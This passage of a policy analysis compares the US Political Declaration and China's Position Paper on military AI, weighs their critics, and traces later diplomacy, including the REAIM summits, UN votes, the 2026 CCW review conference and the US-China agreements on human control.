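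Javadi and Onderco object mainly to the Declaration's method. They accept that European governments broadly share its aims, but they prefer the REAIM summits because these include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments from both camps. They advise Washington to support that process instead of trying to lead. They don't think either initiative can establish global rules, and they want the UN to take over eventually.

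Steene and Jenks offer the main defence. They do not answer these critics by name, but they concede the central point, calling the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". They expect the endorsing states to meet, exchange lessons and help each other improve, and norms to develop from that practice. This is a reasonable account of how a non-binding text can have an effect, since an army with no procedure for testing AI may well copy one from an ally. But it comes from two Pentagon advisers, one of whom worked on the text, and it depends on the meetings continuing. By February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, described the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggested that REAIM take some of it on. Horowitz had praised the range of endorsers in 2024, when he was a Pentagon official.

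Depp, a supporter of the Declaration, warned in March 2024 that talking only to states that already agree "does little to change behavior". He wanted Washington to recruit undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. He also wanted it to recruit the Philippines, where the United States might base autonomous systems, and Norway, a NATO ally that had not yet endorsed the Declaration.

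Three of Depp's colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin, wrote about the Declaration in November 2025, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in South Korea. Their Breaking Defense article, *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, urged the Trump administration to build on the Declaration by sharing methods for checking that AI-enabled weapons perform as designed. They argued that accidents could harm civilians, escalate crises, turn the public against military AI and slow its adoption. They also urged Washington to make its systems compatible with those of allies and to talk to Beijing about shared dangers. Their priority for those talks was to extend the existing US-China understanding on human control over nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and to work out how to implement and verify it.

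This plan is more realistic than waiting for Beijing to change its mind, because it does not require China to endorse the Declaration. But Stokes, Scharre and Wallin also describe standard-setting as a contest and a source of pressure on China. Chinese officials who already suspect that American norms are a competitive tool would find support for that view in the article.

### Assessments of the Chinese text

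Megha Pardhi, a China analyst at India's Takshashila Institution, wrote one of the first detailed critiques of the Position Paper, in Asia Times in December 2021. Among other points, she notes that AI is a range of techniques, many of which have both civilian and military uses. An army can later use a model trained on civilian data, so restrictions on the military use of data would be hard to apply. A face-recognition system built for a security checkpoint could also help to kill an enemy leader. She concludes that the paper's caveats might make it meaningless in practice.

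The rest of her article is about motive, and its evidence is thinner. Pardhi thinks Beijing wanted to look responsible and shape the debate, which is plausible for almost any government that publishes such a paper. She also suggests that China feared it could not catch up, or, less likely, that the PLA had already reached the level it wanted. These would be nearly opposite reasons for proposing the same rules. Her claim that the word "proliferation" shows that Beijing sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction is weaker still, because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also uses the word for cyber weapons in its 2025 white paper.

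The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed China's position paper as "gibberish" because it did not restrict machines that choose and attack targets on their own. The paper bans no such weapons, but the article does not address the paper's requirement that relevant weapons remain under human control, which would restrict autonomous weapons if China defined that control. China proposed a narrow ban in 2022. The article's claim that neither country had any rules restricting autonomous weapons was also too broad, since the Pentagon's 2012 directive already governed how American forces could develop and use them.

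The harshest judgement comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank sceptical of arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that US courts and officials would enforce a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that China ignored it. They also argue that China would gain from rules that slowed everyone else, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They add that nobody could verify compliance, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

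The argument about verification is serious and does not depend on anyone's intentions. Dodge and Hochberg infer the claim about cheating from China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. None of these is evidence that China plans to break an AI agreement. China's own preferred example is evidence against the claim. Its 2025 white paper claims more inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention than any other party, 701 by the end of 2024. But an agreement on AI might not have inspectors, as that treaty does. Dodge and Hochberg are also writing about China's 2025 plan for global AI governance, not the Position Paper.

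Chinese officials have defended the paper mostly by restating its aims. Li Song said that regulating military AI would help manage risks and promote trust between countries, China Daily reported. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said it promoted the idea of "smart for good", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). In March 2026, when a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI, a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, again called for human control of weapons, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). These statements show that China's public position has been steady for more than four years, but they give no details of how the PLA applies it.

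In *With AI, best choice is cooperation*, Sun and Zhao (2023), two Chinese scholars at Tsinghua, called the REAIM Call to Action a "valuable consensus" and proposed that China and the United States build on it with common standards and exchanges of researchers. They blamed American sanctions and the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act for making cooperation harder. Their article does not discuss what China might do to reassure others about its own military programmes.

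The Lancaster study, which examined 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, gives a better view of what Chinese specialists were telling each other. Most of the articles were by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics at Chinese institutions. Ninety mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. The writers treated the United States as a benchmark and a model, worried that China was falling behind, and overwhelmingly wanted faster adoption. One engineer wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up". Only a few urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

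These findings support Pardhi and Dodge and Hochberg on one point, that Chinese strategists felt behind. They do not show that this feeling produced the Position Paper, let alone that China planned to cheat. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* states that the articles do not represent the PLA's official stance, and a search for titles about military AI will tend to find writers who are enthusiastic about it. The study treats Beijing's calls for regulation as progress but leaves open how far China's actions will match them. It also suggests that the United States could influence Chinese practice by example, because Chinese strategists already study and copy American policies. If so, the procedures in the Declaration could affect the PLA even without China's endorsement.

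### Objections that apply to both texts

Klare's objection about enforcement applies at least as strongly to the Position Paper. States that endorse the Declaration promise to implement specific measures and to publish some information about them, whereas China set itself no reporting requirement. Outsiders cannot check a government's conduct under either text, because the Declaration's audits are internal and the Chinese paper provides for none. Kania (2020), in a Brookings Institution study of Chinese AI weapons, had already noted that it was difficult to judge how sophisticated the systems that China advertised as autonomous were.

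The Next Web's complaint that the Chinese paper bars no autonomous weapon also applies to the Declaration. Human Rights Watch's complaint about undefined words fits both documents, since it applies to "appropriate" in the American measures and "human control" in the Chinese paper. Pardhi thinks China wanted to appear responsible in order to shape the rules, and Zhu and Su say almost exactly the same of the United States. Both claims may be right, but a government that wants to look responsible can still propose useful rules.

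Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating is harder to apply here because they assume a treaty that American courts and officials would enforce while China evaded it. Neither document is a treaty, so an American administration could abandon the Declaration as freely as China could disregard its paper.

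## What have the two approaches produced since?

By early December 2026, neither approach had produced a binding rule on military AI. The US Political Declaration had gained few endorsers since its first plenary in March 2024, and states at the CCW in Geneva had agreed only to keep discussing autonomous weapons. The newest agreements came from direct talks between the US and China, outside the UN and the REAIM summits.

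### The summits and the Declaration

The United States and China both signed the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action, including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states signed the outcome document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

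The United States endorsed the Seoul text under President Biden but declined to endorse the A Coruña text under President Trump. That refusal doesn't show that it has dropped the Political Declaration, because a government can turn down a text written by others and still keep its own.

It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the Declaration, which it does not appear to have withdrawn or publicly reaffirmed. The endorsing states had planned to meet again in 2025 after a year of work in three groups, but there is little public evidence that they did. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were writing about the Declaration's capacity-building in the past tense. Endorsing states can keep testing and auditing their systems without US-led meetings, but they will learn less from one another.

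### The votes at the United Nations

In November 2025 the United States voted against three resolutions in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The committee approved the resolution on military AI by 166 votes to five, and the one on AI in nuclear command by 115 to eight. The resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) received 156 votes in favour, and China abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

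The American vote on LAWS was a reversal, since the United States had supported the November 2023 resolution. The United States opposed the military AI resolution, which 166 of the UN's 193 members supported, so more than half of the US Declaration's 58 endorsing states must have voted for it.

The United States had already committed itself to human control over nuclear launches, both in its own policy and in a statement with China, so its vote on nuclear command does not mean that it now wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. More likely, the administration objects to the UN's role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He was writing about talks with China ten months after the votes,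 so his comment is only indirect evidence of the reasons for them.

China's abstention on LAWS fits its position on a treaty. Beijing says it would support a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", but that phrase includes no date or test. Judging by China's 2022 working paper, Beijing probably wouldn't consider conditions ripe until other states accepted something close to the paper's five criteria for an unacceptable weapon.

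Unlike the United States, China accepts a treaty in principle. The practical difference is small for now, because China decides for itself when its condition is met and can wait indefinitely without opposing a treaty.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

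Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference, on the Monday. Løvold reports that a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The majority then gave up one element after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. The table follows Løvold's account of the drafts.

| Stage | Proposed task |
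|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
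| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Russia opposed the word "negotiate" to the end, and delegates told each other that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia also reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", which the final text left out. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week and for the diluted report that the GGE adopted in September, but he does not describe an American refusal on the last night.

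Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of his account comes from corridor conversations. The Associated Press supports his main points, reporting that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. It also reports that advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive and called the result a "significant achievement". She has a point, because the parties now have an instrument to work on and a target date, though they have not agreed on whether it will be binding or what it will contain.

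Neither report names China among the states that weakened the draft, but this is weak evidence of what the Chinese delegation did in closed meetings. The result suits China's stated position, since it keeps the subject in the CCW and leaves the treaty question open. Løvold writes that the mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. China has the same veto under the consensus rule.

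In September the Chinese state news agency Xinhua had already accused the United States and Russia of weakening safety provisions in the UN talks, in the headline of an article based on the Washington Post.

Even a binding instrument from this process would cover only part of what the two governments' documents cover, because the mandate is about autonomous weapons. It does not extend to software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, or to the wider questions of military advantage and strategic balance in the Position Paper.

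### Direct talks, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the meeting focused on military uses but was "a mismatch". The US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

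In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a statement the security scholar Erica Lonergan quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The statement covers only the decision itself, whereas the nuclear measure that Washington had removed from the Political Declaration a year earlier would also have applied to software that analyses early-warning data. If such software wrongly reported an incoming attack, a president could order a nuclear strike because of the error and still act consistently with the statement, since a human would have made the decision.

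The two governments then had no official forum for developing the idea. Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that, as of September 2026, the Geneva meeting was still the governments' last official AI dialogue. During Trump's visit to Beijing that May, he and Xi had agreed to resume talks, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

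US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September. The US proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their published accounts of these two points are almost identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House fact sheet that Stan quotes, and "in November 2026" in the Chinese list of results, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

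The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and it called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese list calls them the AI Dialogue and uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese account of Xi's next meeting with Trump, in November, still has him saying "AI".

The Chinese account of the September talks also included the statement that AI "must be kept under human control". This is close to the language of the Position Paper, but the paper applied it to weapon systems. The 2026 sentence applies it to AI in general, which could include civilian systems such as chatbots.

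Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Xinhua lists this agreement after the eight main results and does not connect it with AI. It could still matter for military AI, since officers would probably need to contact each other if an autonomous aircraft or vessel did something that neither side had ordered. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

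On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the dialogue's launch. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the announcement does not show that delegations had met for the promised exchange.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements. He also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

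Later in the interview Bessent described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an offensive with a hundred attack drones, which then chose their own targets without supervision, the offensive would satisfy this narrow version because a human launched it. The broad version would require a person to take part in each decision to strike. Even then, "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", because somebody who only watches a screen is arguably involved.

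The Chinese account does not include either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or attribute any statement about AI to Trump.

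There are at least two plausible explanations. The leaders may have discussed military decisions and Xinhua left that part out, or Bessent may have been giving his own reading of Xi's more general phrase. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right. Bessent's claim is believable, because China has asked for human control of weapons since 2021 and a promise this loose would barely restrict it. But a treasury secretary's description in a television interview is weaker evidence of an agreement than the agreed wording of the 2024 nuclear statement. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

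### Confidence-building, not arms control

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that it made more sense to judge the September agreements as confidence-building measures, since they were not arms control. A dialogue and a communication channel do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They can lower the risk of accidental escalation even while the rivalry continues.

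Lonergan's case rests on the mixed interests of both governments. Both want to win: Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But both are also nuclear powers that are bringing AI into their forces and decision-making, and both worry about the possible consequences. Lonergan cites the Position Paper's warning about strategic miscalculation as evidence that China recognised the danger in 2021. She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a threat to the security of the Communist Party, so the two sides may not have the same risks in mind when they talk.

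This is a fair way to judge the September agreements, and it makes Dodge and Hochberg's objection about verification less important. A country can benefit from a call explaining that a drone has malfunctioned without having inspectors, as long as it has some reason to believe the caller.

Lonergan compares these efforts with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, some of which were quite specific. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, and their navies met regularly to review problems. The AI channel is not yet as detailed. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The term could cover a military drone that crosses a border, an AI system that breaks into a foreign company's network, or both. These cases would involve different officials,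 and a government that wanted to stay silent could say that the event did not qualify.

The Shenzhen understanding is in one respect closer to arms control than anything the two leaders agreed in September. A rule against launching major operations without a human would limit what armed forces may do, which a communication channel does not. But the understanding has no known means of verification, and an outside observer usually could not tell whether a person or a program had started an operation.
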